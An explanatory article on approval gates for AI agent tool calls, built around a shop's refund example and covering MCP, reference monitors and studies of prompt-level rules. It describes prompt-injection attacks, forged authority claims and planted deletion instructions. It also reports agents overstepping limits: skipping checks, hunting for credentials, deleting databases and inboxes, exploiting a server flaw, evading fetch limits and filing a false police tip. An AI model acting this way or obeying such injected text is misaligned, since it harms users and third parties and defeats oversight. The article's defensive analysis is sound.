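# Approval boundaries for AI agent actions: which tool calls run freely, which need the user, and which need an administrator

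## What is an approval boundary?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read records, send messages, move money or delete data. An approval boundary is a rule that determines whose consent, if any, each of those actions needs. Some actions run immediately, some wait for approval from the person who gave the agent its task, and others wait for approval from a designated approver, such as a manager. The software around the model enforces the rule regardless of what the model outputs.

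Such rules are already common in commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of the ways people control agents, counted 5 academic papers, 15 production systems and 4 plugins with a mechanism that pauses the agent for a human decision. Configuring the agent's scope was the only other kind of control as widespread in industry.

For example, a support worker at an online shop might answer customers with the help of an agent that has five tools: looking up an order, drafting a reply, sending an email, issuing a refund and deleting a customer record. The support worker may approve refunds of up to $200, and the finance manager must approve larger ones.

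### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes that a $140 coat arrived torn, and the support worker asks the agent to deal with it. The model has no connection of its own to the shop's database or payment system. An ordinary program, the runtime, stands between the model and the tools, and the work goes round in a loop:

1. The runtime sends the model the support worker's request, together with a description of the five tools and the arguments each one accepts.
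2. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it names the order look-up and supplies the order number.
3. The runtime reads the request, runs the look-up and gets the order record.
4. The runtime adds the record to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.
5. The model outputs another tool call, say a refund of $140, or ends the loop with a plain reply to the support worker.

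The large providers all document roughly this cycle. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes it as a contract between the application and the model, under which "the model never runs anything on its own." In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application also runs the code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the runtime (which Bolin calls the "harness") executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin adds that one user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which matters for any proposal to have a person review each one.

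The approval gate sits between steps 2 and 3. At that point the refund is only text containing a function name and an amount, and the runtime doesn't have to run it. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, the permission function can allow the call, prompt a person, or deny it. A denial need not end the task, because the runtime can return a message reporting the refusal and the model can then try another plan. *Kairos* (2026), a system that holds an agent's outgoing effects for checking, requires this message because without it the agent would carry on as if the action had happened.

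An agent's request for a tool call and the execution of that call are separate events, so any measurement of the agent's safety has to count them separately. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) does this with a design that requires a signed, expiring token for any high-risk call. The prompt tells the model about the token, but the model can ignore the prompt, and the runtime independently checks for a valid token. With a forged record in the context, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden call in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The runtime rejected every unauthorised call, but it was designed to, so this result isn't evidence that the models behaved well. The attempt rates also come from models that newer ones have since replaced. Still, the gap between attempted and executed calls shows why the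 gate should be in the runtime, where it can stop a transfer of money even if the model attempts one nearly every time.

Tools that run on the provider's own servers are an exception to this loop. When an application enables web search, web page fetching or code execution through Anthropic, the operation has usually finished before the application receives the response. A gate in the shop's runtime comes too late for those calls, so the shop has to decide beforehand whether to enable the tool. The five tools in the example all run on the shop's side, where the gate can stop them.

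Many agents also use tools that other companies supply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an application finds and calls these tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation calls the application a "host" and the program that offers the tools a "server". The host requests a list of tools and receives each one's name, description and accepted arguments. To use a tool, the host sends its name and arguments and gets back a result. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, so a great many tool calls now have this form.

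The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the approval boundary to the host application. Its *Tools* (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but does not prescribe how to ask. A server can describe how its tool behaves, but the host must treat that description as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A server can also answer a call with a request for further input, such as confirmation from the user. The MCP overview requires hosts to obtain consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Two applications can therefore connect to the same refund tool, and one may ask the user before every call while the other never asks.

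### Three levels

Agno, a framework for building agents, publishes a simple scheme with three levels, which differ in who decides.

| Level | Who decides | Agno's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk action | Nobody; the call runs | Reading files, querying a database, summarizing a document |
| User approval | The person who gave the agent the task | Sending an email, writing to a file, running a shell command |
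| Admin approval | A designated approver who is not that person | Issuing a refund, granting permissions, deleting customer data |

Agno advises putting most actions in the top row, because requiring approval for reads slows the work for no reason. Its example for the bottom row is a $10,000 refund, which a user can request from the agent but should not approve.

The shop's rule is more detailed than this table. Agno lists refunds as needing an admin, but the shop splits them at $200, so two calls to the same tool can go to different people. The gate must therefore check the amount in the call as well as the tool's name. Agno's examples alone are not enough to decide where the other four tools belong. A developer using Agno's framework can also combine the levels by marking a refund tool so that the user first confirms that they want the refund and an admin then approves the amount.

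For admin approval, the runtime has to store the held call, since the finance manager may not look at it until tomorrow, and identify who is answering. Agno's *Approval* page explains that the run pauses and the framework writes a pending record to a database, but the developer's application must control who can resolve the request. If the shop's developer left out that control, the support worker could approve a $450 refund and the records would still contain an approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly distinguishes in its guidance for agent builders between interactive cases where the end user is also the approver and slower workflows with separate reviewers.

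Agno also offers an "audit" setting, which doesn't make the run wait for an admin. Two pages of its documentation disagree on whether the run waits for the user. According to one, the run continues while the framework logs the call. According to the other, the run pauses for the user's ordinary confirmation, and the framework then records the outcome.

### The older security ideas

In computer security, the idea of checking requests at a guarded point long predates language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, popularized the term "reference monitor" for a component that checks each attempt by a user or program to use a resource and lets it through only if the policy allows it. A reference monitor must have four properties.

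- Non-bypassable: no route to the resource goes around the monitor. If the shop's agent could also run commands on a machine that stores the payment password, it could send money without touching the refund tool, and the $200 limit would mean nothing.
- Evaluable: people can analyse and test the monitor thoroughly enough to know that it works.
- Always invoked: the check happens on every attempt, including the retry after a timeout.
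- Tamper-proof: nothing the monitor restrains can alter it. An agent with write access to the file that contains the $200 limit fails this test.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) collected design rules for systems that several people share. One is complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object for authority. For a conventional program, this is nearly the same as "always invoked". It is harder to achieve for agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a single agent action may reach across tools, other agents and outside services, so a check on the first call can miss what follows from it.

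How much an approval gate catches depends on where it is placed. According to *Kairos*, a monitor at the level of tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. A call to a refund tool contains the customer and the amount, which is nearly everything worth knowing. A call to a tool that runs scripts may reveal very little, because it gives the script's name, while any harm comes from what the script does. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. *AgentBouncer* (2026) works at the lower level of system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system for files or network connections. It can block one bad step inside a tool's execution and let the harmless steps finish. Both systems intervene before an action takes effect, unlike a log or an alarm.

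Failing closed means denying an action when a check is missing, broken or unanswered. The principle comes from what Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless specified conditions for allowing it are met. If the shop's gate cannot reach the database that contains the order total, or the finance manager is on holiday and no deputy answers, the refund does not go out. Some designers choose the reverse. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates written as short, fixed checks on the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database. When one of them crashes, the software records the error and lets the call run. The stated purpose is to keep bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate work. That seems the wrong choice for payments, because anyone who found an input that crashed the gate could get past it.

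Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. If the support desk never deletes customer records, the shop can remove the deletion tool from the agent, which leaves no deletions for anyone to review or approve by mistake. *Agentao* supports this by separating registration, which makes a tool available to the model, from authorization, which permits a particular call. Registering fewer tools reduces exposure, but the permission check is still what blocks unauthorized calls.

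With an agent, though, "what the job requires" is not fixed in advance. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report. One plan processes approved records on the local machine. Another retrieves a broader set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions even though the task doesn't, so it is too late to start trimming permissions once the agent has proposed a plan.

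Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it is given. *Agenra* (2026), whose core has machine-checked proofs, acknowledges this limit and adds that the application must still describe its tools and issue approvals correctly. Suppose the shop's limit applies to each refund but not to the total. Two refunds of $150 on one order would then both go to the support worker, and neither would reach the finance manager.

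### Permission and approval

People use "permission", "authorization" and "approval" almost interchangeably, which causes mistakes in this subject. Zhou and Zhang distinguish four terms. Authority is everything someone may access and bring about. A permission is a specific operation that a policy allows. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organisation's rules. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

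At the shop, the support worker's authority includes reading orders and agreeing to refunds of up to $200. "May read order records" is a permission. When the support worker assigns the torn-coat complaint to the agent, the agent receives a grant for that complaint, which covers less than the support worker's full authority. The click that releases the $140 refund is an approval. The refund tool's availability on the agent's list only means that the model can request a refund, and doesn't imply any authority, permission, grant or approval.

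An approval also cannot exceed the authority of the person who gives it. If the support worker clicks "yes" on a $450 refund they have no authority to approve, the gate should still hold the call. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar case in 1975, in which an airline doesn't let reservation agents print passenger lists, so that when the police ask for one, the request reaches the right level of management. An approval gate is close to what they called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access and that leaves room for human judgment.

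A permission lasts until someone withdraws it, while an approval, in the strict sense, covers one tool call and can't be reused. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of formally verified checks for agents, ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the resource, the current state of the data and the details on the user's screen. A user's consent to a $140 refund therefore can't be used to issue a $190 refund, or to issue the $140 refund twice. Zhou and Zhang define approval more loosely, letting it expand what the agent may do in later calls. In practice, an "always allow" button does this. It creates a standing rule that allows a whole class of calls before anyone has seen them, even though it looks like an approval of the call on the screen.

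An agent might read a customer's email containing the sentence "your finance team has already agreed to this refund". Under *LEANGUARD*'s rules, such text is information and never counts as evidence of consent, even if it is true. The refund stays on hold until the finance manager answers through the approval screen.

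## Why not put the rule in the prompt?

The shop could skip the approval gate and write its refund limit into the agent's instructions: "Never refund more than $200 unless the finance manager has agreed." A rule in the prompt takes a minute to write and needs no programmer. It can also cover things that are hard to express in code, such as which complaints look suspicious. Models follow instructions like this most of the time.

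A rule in the prompt only changes what the model is likely to output. If the model still outputs a call for a $450 refund that breaks the rule, the runtime pays it, because no other part of the system checks the amount.

### How a written rule fails

A model receives the shop's rule, the support worker's request, the customer's email and the order record as one long sequence of text. Developers can label who wrote which part, but the model still has to work out which parts to obey, and it can get this wrong. A customer can exploit this by writing an email that reads like an instruction to the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, identifies tool outputs as the place where hostile content enters. The shop can't keep customers' emails away from the agent, since it has to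 read them to answer them.

A rule can also fail without an attacker. If it forbids the most direct way to finish a task, it conflicts with the prompt's instruction to finish that task. In one case Anthropic describes, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent understands what the user wants but takes steps towards it that the user would not have approved.

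The shop's rule also makes an exception for larger refunds that the finance manager approves. If someone writes that they are the finance manager and approve the refund, the exception seems to apply, but the model can't tell from the text who typed it.

Finally, the rule can drop out of the conversation. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, many agents replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out the refund limit, the model continues without it. Compaction doesn't affect a limit set in the runtime.

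### An allowlist in the prompt

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models break a rule of this kind. The experiment used a registry of 507 tools in Model Context Protocol format, covering services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool belonged to a domain, such as payments, analytics or user identity. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that gave an agent from one domain a reason to use a tool from another. In one task, an agent that managed customer records had to update a client's record and charge the client's card for a renewal.

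The tasks came in four kinds, with 50 of each. Some named the forbidden operation outright and some only implied it. Others claimed special authority, or began with a harmless step that led to a forbidden one. The model chose from between 71 and 182 tools, under one of three conditions:

- No rule: the model saw the tools of both domains and had no guidance.
- Allowlist: the model saw the same tools, with a system prompt that listed the ones it could call and forbade all others, however anyone framed the task.
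- Proxy: a program between the model and the tools removed the other domain's tools before the model saw the list.

The table gives the share of tasks on which each model chose an unauthorised tool.

| Model | No rule | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist helped two of the models a lot and Qwen only a little. On tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen chose an unauthorised tool 58% of the time with the list and 52% without it.

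Haiku was most vulnerable to claims of authority. With no rule, it chose a forbidden tool on 96% of those tasks, including one in which a self-described chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent $5,000 refund. The allowlist cut the rate to 22%, which was still Haiku's worst result with the allowlist in place. Uppala suggests that training rewards models for completing tasks and following authority figures, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

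Each agent has a signed token that contains its role, and a policy file lists the domains open to that role. When the agent's application requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those in the permitted domains. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, so a call fails if it uses a tool name that the model invented or copied from a malicious message. In Uppala's local test, returning the filtered list took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds.

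The main test may make the models look worse than they would be in use, because Uppala forced them to call a tool every time, even though the right response to many of the requests was to call nothing and explain why. In a second test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their authorised tools could not meet. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku called no tool on 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

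Haiku's 11.5% is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when it can stop. Its restraint may not come only from following instructions, since under the same prompt it completed only 19.3% of legitimate requests exactly as intended, which could mean that it avoided tool calls in general. The second test also counts only whether a model called a tool, not whether the tool was unauthorised, so its results can't be used to improve on the 4.0% to 37.0% range.

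The choice of models also limits the result. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small enough to run on a single graphics card, and Haiku 4.5 was the small, fast model in Anthropic's range. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026. Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt and acknowledges that a more elaborate one might do better. Uppala also concludes that a model's general ability doesn't predict how well it obeys an allowlist, but three models are limited evidence for that. The percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to how other agents will behave. The finding more likely to hold elsewhere is that the same written rule can work much better on one model than on another, with about a ninefold difference in this test.

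The proxy's zero differs because it follows from the design. A model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list, and the second check rejects any call to a tool left off the list. This protection covers only hidden tools. The shop can hide its deletion tool from the support agent, but it has to leave the refund tool visible so the agent can refund a $140 coat. A $450 refund goes through the same tool, and Uppala's scoring would count it as authorised.

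The proxy also depends on whoever issues the tokens and maintains the tool registry, and it doesn't protect against an agent handing the job to a second agent with wider permissions.

### Telling the model to get approval first

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a rule closer to an approval boundary, and used much newer models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All three received the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed operations five times. Thirty of the operations were ordinary work, and 30 were openly dangerous, such as deleting protected files. In 59 others, a dangerous command was disguised, for instance by writing a file's location in an unusual form. The rest covered tampered approvals and broken set-ups.

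The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable decisions) and 94.7% of the disguised ones. A gate that Jing built outside the model let far fewer through.

How bad the 78.1% is depends on what counts as authorisation. GPT-6 Astra took the bare request "please execute this" as approval. Jing treats that as a failure, but a person might also take the request as approval, since a user who asks for a deletion has in some sense agreed to it. With the rule in the prompt, the model had to decide whether a request was also an approval. A runtime can settle this beforehand by accepting approvals only from the approval screen.

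The scoring adds a second ambiguity. A model could answer that the operation should run, that it should not, or that someone should confirm it first. Jing's headline figures count "confirm first" as permission, on the assumption that no person is present and the agent approves its own request. That is a reasonable worst case for an agent working alone with nothing to make it wait for an answer. But a model that asked for confirmation, exactly as the prompt required, is then counted as having allowed the operation.

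By Jing's headline measure, GPT-6 Astra permitted all 150 openly dangerous operations. But it could have asked about every one of them, since 32.7% of its 750 decisions, or about 245, were to ask. The 78.1% is therefore a ceiling on how often the models would have run an openly dangerous operation without asking, and the true rate could be much lower. GPT-6 Astra can't also have asked about all the disguised operations, which account for another 295 decisions. Even if all its requests fell in these two groups, it went ahead without asking in at least 200 of the 445 decisions, or about 45%.

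The models were also inconsistent. Jing set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, but the five runs of a case still agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. If a developer tries a prompt-level rule once and it works, that is weak evidence that it will work on the next run.

### Failures without an attacker

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected the OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction, which by Yue's account lost the instruction.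 The agent started deleting messages, and Yue ran to the computer hosting it to stop it.

Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. The explanation is Yue's own, and she also said she might have missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she earlier removed all those she could find in the agent's files. Under either explanation, a mail tool that held deletions until she clicked to approve them would have kept the messages safe. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also concludes from the case that a person may step in too late once an agent is running.

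A similar failure in July 2025 did more damage. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Despite the freeze, the agent could still connect to the database and delete it.

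Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a software project, and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A rule such as "confirm before deleting anything the user didn't ask you to delete" would have helped little, because the agent could have taken the request as permission.

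Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases that October, some involving US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

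On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, submitted a false police tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A rule in the prompt would have helped only if its author had foreseen that a random page might contain such a form, or had thought to forbid submitting forms in general. A gate that holds every call it has no rule for doesn't require its author to do either.

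Software limits can fail too, as when the model used link shorteners to get around the fetch tool's limits. A short link has a different address from the page it leads to, so a check that looks only at the address in the call will miss the real destination. Moving a rule out of the prompt doesn't help much if the new check is easy to bypass. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. That removes the capability, much as Uppala's proxy removes a tool.

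### Small failure rates over many calls

These incidents don't reveal how often agents break their instructions, because nobody reports the sessions that go well. The rate may be very low. Even so, a busy agent makes a great many calls. As an illustration, suppose a model breaks a prompt-level rule on 1 call in 10,000, and that each call is independent of the others. Over 50,000 calls, the chance of at least one failure is

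1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 99.3%

and the expected number of failures is five.

The calculation assumes that every call could break the rule. At the shop, most calls look up an order or draft a reply, so the refund limit doesn't apply to them. If only 1 call in 100 involves a request for more than $200, only 500 calls could break the rule, and the chance of a failure falls to about 4.9%. That risk may be tolerable for a refund, but less so for deleting the whole customer database.

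In some settings, it is optimistic to assume that failures are independent. A customer who finds a wording that gets past the model can reuse it and post it online, so failures may cluster. An average failure rate from ordinary use is little help in predicting how often the model will fail in those conditions.

Low failure rates are also hard to establish by testing. If a model passes all of 200 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 trials without a failure, and the developer would have to repeat them after changing the model or the prompt. A line of code that compares the refund with $200 gives the same answer each time. It can contain a bug, but a few tests around the limit will probably find it, and replacing the model won't reintroduce it.

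### Newer models, and what prompts are good for

One argument for putting the rule in the prompt is that models are getting much better at following such rules. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's test results for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a failure rate of 0.8% on a test of reckless actions, down from 25.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs. On a harder test of destructive behaviour, in which the testers had written the start of the model's output, it acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

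Those figures concern reckless behaviour. Resistance to injected instructions is a separate skill, and models of about the same age can differ widely in it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did in the forged-record test of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. How a company trains its model seems to matter at least as much as the model's age. An operator who has chosen a resistant model is much safer than the older attack rates suggest.

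The reply is right about the trend, and it weakens any argument that relies on Uppala's percentages. But even a perfectly obedient model would have to check a record that the customer can't write to in order to verify a claim that the finance manager has agreed, and the protection would then come from the record. Such a model also can't obey an instruction that compaction has deleted.

A well-written prompt is still worth having alongside the gate because it leaves fewer unauthorised attempts for the gate to catch. Uppala's allowlist cut Llama's unauthorised choices from 66.0% to 4.0%, and all three models completed slightly more legitimate requests with the list than without it. However, Uppala estimates that a list for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) to each request, and the developer would need a correct version for every role.

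Prompts can also explain the gate to the agent. When Anthropic's coding agent has an action blocked, the refusal includes an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The shop could tell its agent that refunds over $200 go to the finance manager, so that the agent gathers the order number and photographs of the torn coat before it makes the request. If the agent ignores this advice, the finance manager gets a poorly prepared request, but the refund still can't go out without the manager's approval.

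Some rules have to remain in the prompt because no simple check can express them. The shop may want its agent to apologise without admitting legal fault, or to ask a question when a complaint is unclear. A gate that checks only a tool's name and arguments can hold an email for approval, but it can't assess whether the tone suits an angry customer. Here the shop depends on the model's judgement and on the support worker who reads the draft before it goes out.

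## Which actions need approval?

An approval gate can hold any call, so the shop has to decide which calls to hold. If the gate holds every call, the support worker must approve each order look-up, but if it holds too few, the agent can email the wrong customer or delete a record before anyone notices.

### Five criteria

Five questions about a call cover most of what the published schemes look at.

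- Does it change anything? Looking up an order doesn't, while a refund or a deletion does. Calls that change something have become much more common. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, cite an analysis by Stein in which tools that modify outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.
- Can someone reverse it? Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sorts actions by whether a second action can fully, partly or never make up for the first. The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund but may not get the money. Nobody can unsend an email, and Tallam requires explicit authorisation for actions of that kind.
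- Who else does it affect? A draft reply stays inside the shop until someone sends it.
- How sensitive is the data? Yan rates this separately from the type of action, because reading a bank record changes nothing but still exposes financial information.
- How much money, or how many records, does it involve?

Reversing an action may not reverse its consequences. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. At the shop, the agent might promise a customer a replacement coat by mistake, and the customer might throw the torn one away before the agent sends a correction an hour later.

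*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two criteria that concern the agent more than the action: how confident it is that it understood the user, and whether it has done this kind of thing before. The runtime can check the second against its log and, for instance, hold the first refund to a new account for approval. Confidence is harder to use because it may be high even when the agent has misread the request. The guide also recommends approval for every irreversible action, including every email. That seems too strict for a message that only confirms receipt of a complaint.

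### Why the tool's name is not enough

The shop's $200 limit requires the gate to read the amount in the call, since a $20 refund and a $5,000 refund use the same tool. Other arguments also affect a call's risk. An email to the customer named on the order is routine, but the same text sent to an unknown address could be a data leak. A look-up tool may return one order or the whole order history. The risk of a database query tool depends almost entirely on the query, which can count yesterday's orders or delete them. The approver needs to see these details too, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call goes out.

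A tool call's arguments aren't always enough to tell whether it needs approval. A $140 refund looks ordinary until the gate compares it with the order, which cost $90. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within the budget, but together they exceed it. When the agent cancels, the flight is non-refundable. A gate could have caught this only by keeping a running total.

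A tool's risk also depends on what other tools the agent has. A March post on tool labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains this using what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions and then send the attacker private data. The shop's agent has all three because it reads order records and customers' emails, and sends emails. That is a reason to hold its outgoing emails for approval, even though most are harmless.

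### Published schemes

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three levels by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible and run freely. Notify actions are medium-risk and run without approval, but an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit approval before they run. AWS recommends writing these levels as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act.

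A notify action doesn't wait for approval, so the notification helps only if the operator can still correct or undo the action. Notifying works for changing the delivery date on an order that hasn't shipped, but much less well for a payment.

GitLab, a software development platform, bases approval on the type of operation. Its *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature, defines three classes of tool (read, write and delete) and three modes (allow, ask and deny). By default, read tools run freely, while write and delete tools need the user's approval. Administrators can change the mode for each tool, and setting a tool to "Always Deny" hides it from the agent.

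Neither company rates a shop's tools, but their definitions would give roughly this result:

| Tool | AWS's levels | GitLab's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Autonomous | Allow |
| Draft a reply | Autonomous | Ask |
| Send an email | Approve | Ask |
| Issue a refund | Notify or approve, depending on the amount | Ask |
| Delete a customer record | Approve | Ask |

GitLab's classes are easier to apply because a developer only needs to know what kind of operation the tool performs. But the defaults apply the same rule to a draft nobody has seen and a $5,000 refund, and they let the agent read anything, however private. AWS's levels can separate these cases, but AWS gives no thresholds, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a $60 refund is medium-risk.

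The schemes also need a default for tools and calls that nobody anticipated. GitLab's documentation contradicts itself on this. It names the default table as the fallback, under which a delete tool would need approval, but also says that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". If the second statement is right, a newly added delete tool could run freely until an administrator noticed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a safer order, in which the gate applies the rules that deny calls, then the rules that allow them, and sends any remaining calls to a person.

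A rule about a named tool also leaves a gap if the agent can get the same result another way, which Tallam calls approval evasion. Suppose the shop holds refunds above $200 for approval, and a developer later adds a tool that issues gift cards. An agent whose $450 refund is held could send a $450 gift card instead. Tallam proposes attaching the approval to the capability an action needs, here the ability to give away the shop's money, so that every tool with that capability triggers the same rule.

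This is a better way to write the shop's rule, but someone now has to list every tool's capabilities correctly. It has also had little testing. Tallam measured the core of the policy engine but left a trial of the full system with live agents to future work.

### Labels that come with the tool

The shop's developer knows what the shop's own five tools do. When another company supplies a tool, the developer may have only its description and any labels that come with it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four optional labels, called annotations. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. By default, an application should assume that an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that the tool reaches outside parties.

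According to the March post, applications mostly use the labels to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt. But the labels come from whoever wrote the server, and the protocol doesn't ensure that they are accurate. A tool marked read-only could still delete files, either because its author is malicious or because they made a mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, therefore tells applications never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

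That advice may be stricter than necessary, because a false "destructive" label causes an extra prompt, while a false "read-only" label can remove one. An application could accept "destructive" labels from any server and "read-only" labels only from servers its operator trusts. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) also recommends checking tools before the model sees them and isolating any whose behaviour is uncertain.

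Many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov found that 26.0% of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry had none. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, all fully labelled, and without that publisher the unlabelled share was 47.2%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labelled as performing a destructive operation. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server labelled either all of its tools (72 servers) or none of them (122).

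Applications often ignore the labels anyway. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits handle an ordinary MCP call by default. Thirty-two had no approval step, and only one, OpenAI's Codex, used the labels to decide whether to ask for approval. In a sample of 1,000 server code repositories from the registry, an estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step either (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%).

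Some servers require an argument such as "confirm=true" before they delete anything, but the model can supply that argument itself, so it isn't evidence that a person agreed. Yao and colleagues planted instructions in a tool's output telling the agent to delete a second note. Even when the planted text omitted the argument, the models learned of it from the server's own description and refusal message, and they set it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. The test used five low-cost models, one of which never attempted the deletion, so the rate is weak evidence about the best models.

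Yao and colleagues also estimated the effect of the cautious defaults, under which an application asks for approval unless a label marks the tool as safe. They paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications in their sample. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without approval. If every application followed the defaults, that share would fall to 5.4%, consisting of destructive tools that their developers had labelled as safe. The estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the program that searched for destructive tools missed many of them. Including those raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 applications and kits.

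The drawback is many more prompts. Among tools the search program wrongly flagged as destructive, the application would ask the user in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. Better labels from trusted servers would safely remove many of those prompts.

### Having a model sort the tools

If the labels are missing or unreliable, a language model can label each tool from its description. Yan tested this in August 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5. The model received each tool's name, description and accepted arguments, and labelled the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the effect on others. Three people independently labelled 120 tools for comparison. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test.

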